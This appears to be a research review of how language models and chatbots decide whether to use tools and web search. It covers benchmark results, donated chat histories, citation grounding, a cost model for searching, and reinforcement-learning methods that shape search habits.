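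When a task needs no tools, a model scores 1 if it names or uses none and 0 otherwise, so one unnecessary call lowers the score as much as ten. The average score is therefore the percentage of these tasks on which the model avoided tools. The table also gives the percentage of these tasks that each model completed, as judged by GPT-4.1.

| Model | Tool tasks: judging | Tool tasks: acting | No-tool tasks: judging | No-tool tasks: acting | No-tool tasks completed |
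|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.6 | 81.5 | 94.2 | 58.5 | 60.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.0 | 93.9 | 68.1 | 32.7 | 86.7 |
| o4-mini | 96.9 | 82.7 | 60.1 | 55.0 | 60.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0 | 86.2 | 36.7 | 41.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 98.4 | 96.2 | 44.7 | 14.5 | 96.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.6 | 97.1 | 32.9 | 17.3 | 83.4 |

All of these models recognized nearly every case where a tool was necessary, but they had much more trouble with tasks that needed no tool. GPT-5 correctly judged that it needed no tool on 94.2% of those tasks, but it avoided using one on only 58.5%. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 68.1% and 32.7%.

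Matching the two tests task by task shows that GPT-5.5's stated judgement barely predicted whether it then used tools. It used no tools on 33% of the tasks it had judged to need none, and on 31% of those where it had wrongly judged a tool essential. The same is true of GPT-5, at 59% and 57%, although the second figure rests on only 23 tasks. For o4-mini, judgement and behaviour were somewhat related, at 60% and 44%.

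GPT-5.5 used tools more often than GPT-5 did, both when it needed them and when it didn't. That looks more like a general shift towards using tools than a better sense of when to use them. Training that rewards finished tasks and doesn't penalize extra calls could produce such a shift. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so these rates may be out of date, but the change from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 gives no reason to assume that unnecessary tool use disappears as models improve.

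### Is the gap more than a difference in prompts?

The gap between the two KAware tests may come partly from their different instructions. The judging prompt includes an instruction to mark a tool as unnecessary if the model's own abilities are sufficient, while the acting prompt contains only the task. A model could judge that it can translate a sentence unaided and still use the translation tool, because it was provided and nothing in the prompt discourages its use. Repeating the acting test with the judging criterion in the prompt would show how much of the gap remains.

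Li and colleagues also treat any call on a no-tool task as pure overhead, but it is unclear that every such call was wasted. Four of the five models that most often refrained from calling tools completed only 59% to 61% of those tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its thinking mode refrained on just 14% and completed 96%. The tools may have helped, or the judge may have preferred answers with tool results behind them. Either way, GPT-5 failed about 40% of these tasks, so it is not obvious that it should do them without tools.

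A model that avoids an unnecessary tool call may still fail to answer from memory. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models easy questions with and without a related tool that couldn't help. The share of correct answers fell from 98.2% without the tool to 63.5% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, though it called the tool in only 7.8% of cases. For example, it correctly identified an anemometer when it had no tool, but when given a tool for checking the current weather, it didn't call the tool and replied that it could only provide weather information. The list of available tools evidently affects how a model answers even when the model doesn't call any of them.

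In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models actual web search and found that their decisions to search did not always match their stated need for help. Seven models described 500 people, things and other subjects from real chat logs under three conditions: without search, with compulsory search, and with the choice of whether to search. The researchers separately asked each model whether it needed help. GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after reporting that it didn't need help. Mistral Small 3.1 never searched when given the choice, although compulsory search raised its score from 0.70 to 0.83. This makes it less likely that Mistral's reluctance to search in the news experiment came only from one faulty setup.

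GPT-5.5's results also show why a sensible overall search rate is weak evidence of good choices about when to search. It searched on 32% of the tasks, close to the 39% that would have been best in hindsight. But it scored 0.85, the same as without search, while the best choice on every task would have given 0.94. It apparently searched on about the right number of tasks, but many of them were the wrong ones. The 0.94 is somewhat inflated, since picking the better of two noisy scores on each task raises the average even if search makes no real difference.

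The news experiment and KAware both give each question the same label for all models, although one model may be able to answer a question that another can't. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) instead labeled the questions separately for each model. They asked each model every question ten times without tools, and if it failed even once, they counted the question as one where that model needed help. They used four small open models and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

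With a search tool available, the models searched on 26% to 43% of the questions where they needed help and 17% to 34% of those where they didn't. By this standard, between 31% and 42% of their decisions about whether to search were wrong. GPT-5 mini and Grok did far better on the news questions, but they are also stronger models and had an easier distinction to make. It is hard to tell from the wording of a TruthfulQA question whether a particular model will get it right.

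Cheng and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether it needed a tool, and another to predict whether it would call one. They did this without asking the model, because asking can change its behavior. When the researchers first made the models state whether they needed a tool, the decision to use one changed on 21% to 35% of the TruthfulQA questions. Both classifiers worked to some extent, but the patterns they relied on were almost unrelated at the point where the model begins its reply. In most of the wrong decisions, the first classifier had correctly identified the need, but the model had acted against it.

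The classifier's success alone doesn't show that the model "knew" it should search, because a classifier can find information that the model itself doesn't use. It may also have learned which kinds of question are hard. The researchers therefore let the classifier control the tool on questions it had not seen in training, forcing a search when it predicted a need and blocking one when it didn't. Wrong decisions fell from 30% to 20% for Qwen3-8B and from 29% to 16% for Llama 3.1 8B. Both models contained information that could have improved their choices, but they had not used it.

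## When deployed chatbots search, and what their answers rest on

Researchers chose or wrote the questions in all the experiments so far. Everyday chatbot users ask about a much wider range of things, and many of their messages, such as a request to shorten an email, contain no factual question. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied how often chatbots search in ordinary use. They collected chat histories from users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, then gave 1,000 of the ChatGPT users' messages to newer models from the same four companies.

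### Chat histories from 613 people

European data protection law gives people the right to obtain the data a company holds about them. The researchers recruited 613 people through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. The participants used this right to request their chat histories, then donated the files, which hold 171,264 conversations. The files usually also list the addresses a search returned and the pages the chatbot cited, so the researchers could see when it had searched.

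ChatGPT accounts for 84% of the conversations. Nearly all of its 310 donors come from an earlier collection of 300 people, which *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes. Those donors needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity to take part, so they used ChatGPT much more than most people do. Half lived in the United States and the rest in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. About 30% paid for a subscription, and 60% said they preferred AI tools to search engines for finding information. They had written most of the messages before anyone asked for them, so they had little reason to behave differently for a study.

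Search was rare on every platform when measured by turn (one user message and the reply to it). It was most common for travel, weather, shopping and events, and least common for programming, mathematics and language.

Each platform's users ask different things, so the histories can't be used to compare models on identical messages. To make that comparison, the researchers also sent the same 1,000 prompts to one recent model from each company through its API, which lets programs use a model without the chat app. Each model could search or answer without searching.

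| Chatbot | Turns in the histories | Share with a search | Model in the replay | Searches on 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 690,754 | 6.1% | GPT-5.3-chat | 140 |
| Grok | 53,840 | 5.6% | Grok-4.3 | 766 |
| DeepSeek | 36,020 | 4.8% | DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 |
| Claude | 64,354 | 2.6% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 |

In the histories, ChatGPT searched most often and Claude least often. The order reversed in the replay, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched on nearly six times as many prompts as GPT-5.3-chat.

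### Why the order reversed

The replay counts are so much higher partly because of how Amani and colleagues picked the prompts. Half of the prompts had originally triggered a search in ChatGPT, compared with about one turn in 16 in ChatGPT's full histories. They also used only the first message of each conversation. Later messages often ask a chatbot to rewrite or correct what it has just produced, which rarely calls for a search. The conversations that Karnam and colleagues collected averaged six turns.

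But the choice of prompts can't fully explain Claude's count. Even if Claude searched on all 500 prompts that had triggered a search in ChatGPT, it must also have searched on at least 325 of the other 500, or 65%. By the same arithmetic, Grok-4.3 searched on at least 266 of those other 500 and DeepSeek-v4-flash on at least 84. GPT-5.3-chat, by contrast, did not search on at least 360 of the 500 prompts that had triggered a search in ChatGPT.

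The histories also predate the four replayed models, which the companies released between February and May 2026. Karnam and colleagues' conversations run from December 2022 to January 2026. Search became more common on all four platforms over time, so the histories' averages include long periods when chatbots searched rarely or not at all. Grok, for example, began searching only in early 2026, so its later rate was probably well above 5.6%. Reasoning models searched more than others.

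Claude's donors may also have asked for different things. Programming sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow dominate their search results, which suggests that many of them used Claude for coding, where search is rare on every platform. The replay instead gave Claude questions from ChatGPT users.

Finally, a chat app has its own instructions and may let the user turn search on, but neither applies to an API request. This could help explain why GPT-5.3-chat searched so little. The age of the prompts could also help explain it, since a 2026 model might have learned in training about something that required a search in 2024.

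The researchers didn't measure these causes separately. In the replay, the four models behaved very differently given the same prompts, but 14% and 83% are not estimates of how often people see ChatGPT and Claude search.

The models disagree less about which prompts most need a search. All four searched on about 129 of the 1,000 prompts, based on the totals and averages that Amani and colleagues report for search results. If their decisions had been unrelated, the expected overlap would be only about 52. The other three models therefore also searched on almost all of the 140 prompts where GPT-5.3-chat did. GPT-5.3-chat seems to have a much higher threshold for searching, rather than different criteria for which questions need it.

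### Swapping the instructions

That threshold could come from the model or from its harness. In ChatGPT, OpenAI gives each model written guidance on when to search, and outsiders have reverse-engineered and published several of these texts. Amani and colleagues converted the search instructions in those texts for GPT-5.3-chat, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini to a common format. They then ran each model with the other models' instructions as a developer prompt, which is a standing instruction from whoever builds an application on the API.

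The guidance for o4-mini favors searching most strongly. It requires a search whenever the model is even slightly unsure that its knowledge is current, and ends with "Err on the side of over-browsing". The guidance for GPT-4.1-mini is short and lists four kinds of situation that call for a search. The guidance for GPT-5.3-chat lists nine, including questions about named companies and products, but it also lists cases where a search wouldn't help, such as greetings, creative writing and translation.

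| Model | With GPT-5.3-chat's guidance | With GPT-4.1-mini's guidance | With o4-mini's guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 145 | 169 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 407 | 417 | 440 |
| o4-mini | 478 | 640 | 634 |

With GPT-5.3-chat's guidance, o4-mini searched on 478 prompts, down about a quarter from 634. GPT-5.3-chat's searches increased only from 140 prompts to 169 with o4-mini's guidance, even though that guidance requires a search for almost anything current.

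The two models differ by 494 searches when each has its own guidance. Changing only the guidance changes o4-mini's count by 156 searches and GPT-5.3-chat's by 29, an average of about 93. As a rough division, the guidance accounts for about 19% of the gap and the model itself for about 81%. The smaller differences in the table may be noise, because there is only one count for each combination of model and guidance.

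The researchers conclude that the harness and the model's own tendency both matter, but that the model's tendency dominates. This seems right for these three texts, though the experiment may understate how much effect a harness can have, because a developer prompt only adds to whatever instructions the API already gives the model about its search tool. Wu and colleagues point out that OpenAI's API builds the harness around GPT-5.5, so a researcher who uses the API controls only part of what the model receives.

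Swapping a page of guidance is also a much smaller change than moving a model from a chat interface to a browser. In BrowserArena, o4-mini was the only agent that answered any trivia questions from memory, yet here it searched the most of the three OpenAI models. The questions also differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the browser.

### Answer quality with search on and off

To find out whether the searches helped, Amani and colleagues reran the prompts on which each model had chosen to search, this time with search disabled. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated every answer from 1 to 5 for factuality, completeness and relevance. The table shows the average factuality scores. The last column gives the scores for prompts on which each model chose not to search.

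| Model | Searched prompts, search on | Same prompts, search off | Unsearched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |
| Grok-4.3 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |

Search raised factuality by 0.69 points for GPT-5.3-chat, 0.63 for DeepSeek and 0.51 for Grok, but Claude's factuality score fell by 0.12. Claude's answers became slightly more complete with search but slightly less relevant.

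With search enabled, GPT-5.3-chat's completeness rose from 2.56 to 3.52, more than its factuality did. Without search, a model may reply only that it can't look something up, which would count as a very incomplete answer. Search may therefore help partly by letting the model attempt an answer.

Claude searched on 825 prompts, many of which it could probably have answered without searching, so averaging over all of them would shrink any benefit on the difficult ones. Its result therefore doesn't show that it uses search results badly. A fairer comparison would use the roughly 129 prompts on which all four models searched. The study compares citations on that shared set but doesn't report answer quality for it.

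The automated judge is a bigger worry. Three of the researchers checked it by rating 30 answers themselves. Its factuality score came within one point of their median rating 67% of the time, but on a five-point scale, two people picking scores at random would be that close 52% of the time. The human raters didn't agree much with each other on factuality either. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.005. A low kappa can occur when one rater is consistently stricter than another, but ratings with so little agreement are still a poor basis for trusting the judge.

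The judge also received only the user's message and the chatbot's answer, with no reference answer. The researchers mention giving a judge web search when they later score individual claims, but they don't mention it for this evaluation. A judge without web search could mark a correct recent fact as false, which would penalize the answers that benefited most from a search. It could also favor answers that look well researched.

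Random errors by the judge would largely cancel out over hundreds of answers, but a consistent bias would not. Significance tests wouldn't detect that bias. GPT-5.3-chat's gain is large enough that it probably reflects a real improvement. Claude's loss is statistically significant, but it is small enough that a slight bias in the judge could have produced it.

### Do the unsearched prompts need a search?

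All four models scored highest on the prompts they chose not to search on, so Amani and colleagues conclude that models are quite good at judging when they can answer from memory. The scores do show that the models searched on the harder prompts. With search off, GPT-5.3-chat averaged 2.81 on the prompts it had chosen to search on and 3.97 on the rest, and the gaps for the other three models were about one point or more.

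However, the researchers never reran the unsearched prompts with search forced on. These prompts may have scored high only because they were easier, and easier prompts can still benefit from a search. On the judge's scale, a 4 means minor errors or slightly outdated details, so GPT-5.3-chat's average of 3.97 over 860 unsearched prompts leaves room for improvement.

Wu and colleagues' description task does include the missing comparison, using subjects from the donated ChatGPT logs. They scored each answer by the share of its claims that were correct. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.72 when it could choose whether to search, which it did for 30% of the subjects, and 0.76 when it had to search every time. If its searched answers were equally good in both conditions, searching would have raised its score on the remaining subjects by about 0.06 on average, so by that standard it did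 not choose well when to rely on memory.

GPT-5.5 often chose the wrong subjects to search, but choosing for itself lowered its score only slightly, from 0.86 with compulsory search to 0.85. The subjects in this task were more obscure than most of what people ask a chatbot, and nearly half had no Wikipedia page, which probably makes search look more useful than it would be for everyday messages. A repeat of the comparison on 500 real questions from the same logs, half of which had originally triggered a search, also showed that models' decisions about searching often didn't match what would have helped.

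Searching every time improves some answers but makes others worse. Without search, gpt-oss-120b gave highly factual descriptions of 150 of the 500 subjects. Forcing it to search lowered the rating for 48 of these and raised it for 154 of the other 350. A model therefore needs to predict when a search would improve its answer, which is harder than identifying difficult questions.

### Voting questions with search available

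Election rules are a useful case because they change between elections and official sources can settle the answer. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six chatbots in June 2026 on 150 practical questions about voting in ten US states, asked in English and in Spanish. The chatbots could search the web throughout. A language model flagged possible problems in the 1,800 answers, then seven analysts coded the answers by hand, using reference answers that the researchers had checked against official sources.

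In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, and GPT-5.5 did best at 89%. In Spanish, the overall figure was 55%. Only a third of the answers that cited no sources were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. De la Fuente and colleagues suggest that the model had probably not searched in these cases.

This is consistent with chatbots sometimes answering from memory when they shouldn't, but it is weaker evidence than a comparison with search on and off. The answers without citations may have come more often from weaker models or harder questions. A missing citation also doesn't prove that the model didn't search. The researchers logged whether five of the six models searched, but they report completeness by whether answers had citations, not by whether the model searched. They also reached those five through APIs, so voters using the apps may have seen different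 answers.

Chatbots with search available still gave some outdated answers. For example, Arizona voters in 2026 had five calendar days after the election to fix a signature that didn't match the one on file, but every model except Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the old deadline of five business days. This error could have come from memory or from a page that still showed the old rule. de la Fuente and colleagues suspect that current information was hard to find, because all six models did fairly poorly on Arizona. DeepSeek V4 Pro described the current election cycle as 2025 in 36 answers, which looks more like reliance on training, since few web pages in June 2026 would have given that year. Confirming whether an error came from memory or from a page would require comparing each answer with the pages the model retrieved.

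### Matching claims to pages

Amani and colleagues made this comparison for searched answers from both the chat histories and the replay. A language model first split each answer into atomic claims, which are single statements that can be checked separately. For example, the sentence "The hotel opened in 1921 and has 80 rooms" contains two claims. The researchers then downloaded the pages that the chatbot had cited or found, and a model judged whether the pages supported each claim.

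They checked each claim first against the page cited directly after it, then against the answer's other cited pages, and finally against the search results that the chatbot had not cited. They labeled any claim that still had no support as probably coming from parametric knowledge.

The citation next to a claim supported it 30% to 46% of the time, depending on the platform and setting. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14% to 53% of claims matched only a page that the search had returned but the answer didn't cite. At least 15% to 20% of claims matched nothing the chatbot had retrieved.

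Chatbots cite few pages, which makes the large share of uncited support less surprising. In the histories, when ChatGPT searched, its answer drew on an average of 28 search results and cited four pages. Grok had about 41 results and cited fewer than one page per answer. A reader who follows every citation sees only a small part of what the model could have used. The researchers worry that this denies credit to the uncited sites. It also makes claims harder to check, because the reader may never learn that a supporting page exists.

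Which pages a chatbot can draw on also depends on its search engine. Reddit and YouTube were prominent in ChatGPT's and Grok's results but absent from Claude's. The cited pages tended to come from more popular websites than the search results as a whole. Amani and colleagues call these sites more authoritative, but they measured authority with a ranking of web popularity, which is a loose guide to accuracy.

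About 5% of the pages that ChatGPT cited were missing from its recorded search results. The researchers attribute these addresses, most of which were for Wikipedia, to the model's memory. To look for invented addresses, they counted pages that returned an error and had no copy in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. Only 1% of the addresses attributed to memory met both conditions, compared with 2% of those from search results. Because a search engine had returned that 2%, those pages had presumably existed and then disappeared without being archived. The test can therefore flag real pages as invented, and the 1% gives little reason to think that ChatGPT was inventing addresses.

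### Claims without support

A claim that matches no retrieved page did not necessarily come from memory. The page may have changed before the researchers downloaded it, or its site may have blocked their download program. The chatbot may also have inferred the claim by combining several pages. The judge could also have missed support for the claim. On 30 examples, it agreed with the human majority 93% of the time, but the three human raters agreed with one another in only 78% of comparisons.

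A grounded claim may still have come from the model's memory. The researchers' matching shows which claims a reader could verify from the retrieved pages, but it is only indirect evidence of where the model got them.

They also scored the factuality of individual claims from 1 to 5, this time using a judge with web search. These are the averages for the chat histories:

| Support for the claim | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok | DeepSeek |
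|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation directly after it | 3.47 | 3.92 | 4.40 | 4.17 |
| Another citation in the answer | 3.35 | 3.53 | 4.35 | 4.31 |
| A search result the answer didn't cite | 3.33 | 3.64 | 4.26 | 4.16 |
| No retrieved page | 2.84 | 3.31 | 3.40 | 3.92 |

Scores from different platforms can't safely be compared, because the researchers generally used a different judge for each company's data to avoid sharing donors' conversations between companies. Within each platform, claims without support scored lowest. The gap is clear for ChatGPT and Grok, smaller for DeepSeek, and so uncertain for Claude that there may be no real difference. The three replayed models with usable citations show the same pattern. For GPT-5.3-chat, claims averaged 3.47 with an adjacent citation and 2.60 with no support.

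All of these claims come from answers where the chatbot searched, so we can't conclude from them that chatbots are less accurate when they answer from memory. When a model searches and still finds no page for a claim, the point may be unusually obscure. The comparison also leaves out the well-known facts that models give correctly without searching.

The scoring may also exaggerate the gap. A judge that checks claims on the web will have trouble confirming a claim that no retrieved page supports, and may give it a low score even if it is true. Checking a sample of the unsupported claims by hand against reference works would show how many are wrong.

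ChatGPT's claims averaged only 3.47 out of 5 even when a supporting citation directly followed them. The judge may account for some of that shortfall. But a cited page can also be wrong or out of date, and a chatbot that repeats it accurately will still give the user a false answer.

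## Why models search too much or too little

In Wu and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 searched for about the right number of subjects but often chose the wrong ones. Explaining such mistakes requires a standard for what counts as a good choice.

### When a search is worth its cost

Let $m$ be the chance that an agent answers correctly from memory and $s$ the chance that it answers correctly after searching. Let $c$ be the cost of a search, in money and waiting time, as a fraction of what a correct answer is worth. An answer from memory is then worth $m$ on average and a searched answer $s - c$, so the agent should search when

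$$s - m > c$$

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, derive the same condition for tools in general.

Suppose $c$ is 0.02, so that fifty searches offset the value of one correct answer. An agent asked who founded Apple might have a 99% chance of being right with or without a search, so it should answer from memory. If it is asked when a little-known novel came out, it might have a 30% chance from memory and an 80% chance after searching. The gain of 0.50 is far larger than $c$, so it should search.

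A model shouldn't always search when it doesn't know the answer. If no web page contains the answer, searching won't help. Searching can also turn up misleading pages that make a correct answer less likely, and in that case it is a mistake even if it takes no time or money.

This version of the rule treats a wrong answer as no worse than no answer. Suppose instead that a wrong answer does $w$ times as much harm as a correct one does good, and that declining to answer is worth zero. The agent then has three options, with these values:

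$$V_{\text{memory}} = m - w(1-m), \qquad V_{\text{search}} = s - we - c, \qquad V_{\text{decline}} = 0$$

Here $e$ is the chance of a wrong answer after searching. It can be smaller than $1-s$, because the agent may decline to answer after seeing the results.

If the agent always answers, it should search when $(1+w)(s-m) > c$. Take a question about a drug dose where $m$ is 0.95, $s$ is 0.97 and $c$ is 0.05. Without a penalty for errors, $w$ is 0 and the gain from searching is 0.02, which is less than $c$, so the agent should answer from memory. If $w$ is 3, the gain is four times as large, 0.08, and the agent should search.

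The penalty also makes declining to answer a sensible option. With $w$ at 3, an answer from memory is better than none only if $m$ is above 0.75. Suppose $m$ is 0.3. If a search would produce a right answer 60% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time, it is worth $0.6 - 0.3 - 0.05 = 0.25$, and the agent should search. If it would produce a right answer only 10% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time, it is worth $-0.10$, and the agent should decline without searching.

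An agent has to estimate $m$ and $s$, so its choices depend on its calibration. It searches too much if it underestimates its memory and too little if it overestimates it. Suppose $m$ is really 0.95, $s$ is 0.97 and $c$ is 0.05. Searching gains only 0.02, which is less than $c$, but an agent that puts $m$ at 0.6 expects a gain of 0.37 and searches anyway. If $m$ is really 0.4 and $s$ is 0.8, an agent that puts $m$ at 0.9 expects no gain from searching, so it answers from memory and is probably wrong.

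Good calibration isn't enough for a model to decide well when to search. A model that answers 70% of questions correctly and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for every question, so it can't help the model choose which ones to look up.

### Early ways of estimating what a model knows

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, prompted PaLM-540B, a large Google model, to alternate between written reasoning and actions such as looking up a Wikipedia article. They also tried two rules for combining these lookups with reasoning from memory. The first rule had the model reason through each question from memory 21 times and turn to Wikipedia if its most common answer came up in fewer than half the attempts. Agreement between attempts served as a rough estimate of $m$. The second had the model start with Wikipedia and fall back on memory if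 it had no answer after five or seven steps, depending on the test.

On Fever, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, a model that started from memory and switched to Wikipedia when its answers disagreed was 64.6% accurate, compared with 60.4% for memory alone and 60.9% for Wikipedia alone. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from at least two articles, starting with Wikipedia and falling back on memory scored highest, at 35.1%. Memory alone scored 33.4% and Wikipedia alone 27.4%, so searching every time would have given worse answers than relying on memory. Agreement between answers is an imperfect guide to when to search, because a model can repeat the same mistake in most of its attempts.

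In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) found that models remember facts about popular subjects much better than facts about obscure ones, with popularity measured by Wikipedia page views. Their system therefore retrieved a passage only when the subject's popularity was below a threshold, which they set separately for each type of question, such as questions about a film's director or a person's occupation.

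Their results for one version of GPT-3 show why it helps to choose when to retrieve. The model got 34% of answers right from memory and 41% when it always used retrieval. Retrieval corrected 17% of the answers but turned another 10% from right to wrong, usually because the retrieved passage didn't contain the answer. Always choosing the better method for each question would have given 51%. The best system with a threshold reached 46.5%, though it also had the model write a background passage from memory for some questions.

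Popularity is easy to measure, but it doesn't show what a particular model knows. *Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to decide for itself, by producing a special marker when it needed to retrieve something. Developers could make retrieval more or less frequent by changing how probable that marker had to be before the system retrieved.

Self-RAG's training labels came from GPT-4, which judged whether web documents would help with a response. A smaller model learned to imitate those judgements and labeled the rest of the training text. GPT-4 judged the request, not whether the model in training could already answer it from memory. Self-RAG could therefore learn which kinds of request usually benefit from retrieval, but the labels contained little information about the model's own $m$.

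### What a reward for the final answer teaches

Researchers have since turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each training question, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used it to train models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to search a copy of Wikipedia. The prompt let the model answer directly if it needed no outside knowledge. The reward was 1 if the final answer exactly matched the answer key and 0 otherwise.

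The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1% accuracy on seven question sets, compared with 27.6% for a version given the same kind of training without search. It also searched more often as training went on.

The arithmetic of the training shows why. In GRPO, one of the two algorithms that Jin and colleagues tried, the model makes a group of attempts at the same question, and each attempt gets an advantage:

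$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely.

Suppose a model makes five attempts at a question. Three search and are right, and two answer from memory, of which one is wrong. The average reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.5 and the wrong one has an advantage of −2. The searching attempts therefore have a higher average advantage than the attempts from memory. If all five are right, every advantage is zero, so training doesn't encourage the quicker answers. The model uses the same parameters for every question, so a habit of searching learned on hard questions probably carries over to easy ones.

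*AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the published 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 model and found that it searched on every question, including the 27.6% it could have answered from memory.

*SAAS* tested a Search-R1 model built on a different version of the same base model. It searched on 83% of the questions it could answer from memory, and the rate ranged from 64% to 98% across the seven sets. Always searching is therefore a result of particular training runs, not an inevitable effect of the method. *SAAS* also reports its own training run with the same kind of reward, in which attempts without a search had almost disappeared by step 50. By the end, about half of all searches came after the agent already had enough evidence.

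This behavior is consistent with the models' training. When the reward includes no penalty for searching, $c$ is zero, and a search is worthwhile whenever $s$ is even slightly above $m$. For a small model with a decent search engine, searching every time is then close to the best policy. It becomes overuse when a user minds the delay and expense, or when the results lead the model to a wrong answer on a question it could have answered correctly from memory.

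### Changing the reward

The simplest remedy for excessive searching is to subtract a little from the reward for each search. Lin and colleagues tried this by rewarding a correct answer with 1 point, minus 0.05 per search, and a wrong answer with zero. Searches fell, but accuracy also fell, from 38.1% to 33.2% for their 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Part of the problem may be that GRPO rescales rewards within each group. Suppose all five attempts are right and three of them searched once. Those three get a reward of 0.95 and the other two get 1. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the small standard deviation, which gives the searching attempts an advantage of about −0.8 and the others about 1.2. A 5% penalty can therefore push strongly against searching, and this habit may spread to questions where the model needs to search.

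AdaSearch instead trains the model to judge what it knows, without penalizing searches:

1. The model attempts each question under two prompts, one that requires an answer from memory and one that allows searches. A correct answer earns 1 under either prompt, and the algorithm compares attempts only with others under the same prompt.
2. The researchers then have the model answer each training question several times from memory. If at least half of the answers are right, they label the question "yes", meaning that memory is enough. Otherwise they label it "no".
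3. In a second stage of training, the model sees a question, reasons about whether it can answer from memory, and writes "yes" or "no". It earns 1 if this matches the label.
4. In use, the model makes this judgement first. The system then gives it either the memory prompt or the search prompt.

The table shows averages over seven question sets for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Training method | All answers correct | Direct answers correct | Known answers given without searching |
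|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 23.1% | 23.1% | 100% |
| Search-R1 | 38.1% | almost no direct answers | about 0% |
| Fixed penalty per search | 33.2% | 36.1% | 76.8% |
| AdaSearch | 36.0% | 45.1% | 68.8% |

With a Qwen model, AdaSearch made 34% to 38% fewer searches than Search-R1 and lost about two points of accuracy. Its results with a Llama model of similar size were slightly better. But when the Qwen model relied on memory, it was wrong more often than right, so AdaSearch replaced some overuse of search with underuse.

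The labels partly explain this. Suppose a model answers correctly in five of ten attempts from memory and would in eight of ten after searching. The label still marks memory as sufficient, although skipping the search makes sense only if $c$ is at least 0.3. Accuracy rose when Lin and colleagues raised the threshold above one half, because the model searched more.

Lin and colleagues rate each model's choices with an F1 score, which is twice the product of the last two columns divided by their sum. AdaSearch averages 54.0%, the fixed penalty 47.3% and Search-R1 0.1%. This score is lenient towards models that rarely search. A model that knew 27.6% of the answers and never searched would score 43% by this formula, although the researchers list such a model at 27.6%.

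*SAAS*, from May 2026, keeps a penalty for searches but varies it by question. The model first trains with a reward for accuracy alone, so that it learns to search well, and the penalty begins when its accuracy stops improving. For each question, the current model makes one group of attempts with search disabled and another with search enabled, and the results determine the penalty.

| Result of the attempts | Searches that lower the reward |
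|---|---|
| At least two correct without search | All of them |
| None correct without search, at least one correct with it | Those beyond the fewest that any correct attempt used |
| Anything else | None |

If the penalty were 0.1 for each search beyond those used in the most efficient correct attempt, a correct answer that took three searches would earn 0.7 on a question the model could answer from memory and 0.8 on a question that needed one search. The penalty applies only to fully correct answers, so an agent gains nothing by skipping a search and guessing wrongly.

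The 7-billion-parameter version reached 48.7% accuracy with 0.97 searches per question, compared with 42.9% and 1.25 for Search-R1. On TriviaQA, it made about half as many searches as Search-R1 and was right 74.0% of the time, compared with Search-R1's 68.3%. Its share of redundant searches fell from 18.9% to 6.3%, but it still searched on 46% of the questions it could have answered from memory. GPT-4 judged these answers, while Lin and colleagues required an exact match with the answer key, so the two papers' accuracy figures can't be compared.

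Both the timing of the penalty and the repeated attempts mattered. The 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 45.8% to 40.9% when the penalty applied from the start, and to 42.8% when each question's category was fixed before training. A model's knowledge changes as it trains. In one run, the share of questions it could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300, so categories based on the original model would have been wrong for many questions.

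These experiments used small models searching an old copy of Wikipedia. They show how training can cause models to search too much. But the companies behind the leading commercial agents don't publish their rewards in this detail, so the experiments can't show how much of any particular product's behavior comes from training.

### Misjudged knowledge or free tools

Zeng and colleagues propose two causes of tool overuse. One is a reward that ignores how much the model uses tools. The other is that models underestimate what they can do without tools, which the researchers call an epistemic illusion. Their experiments used a code tool on mathematics problems, and they warn that the results may not apply to search engines.

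Each model attempted every problem 1,024 times without the tool, which gives a good estimate of $m$, and then eight times with it. Tool use was only weakly related to how often a model could solve a problem unaided. Qwen3-8B made an average of 2.2 calls on problems it solved unaided more than 90% of the time, but often made none on problems it almost never solved.

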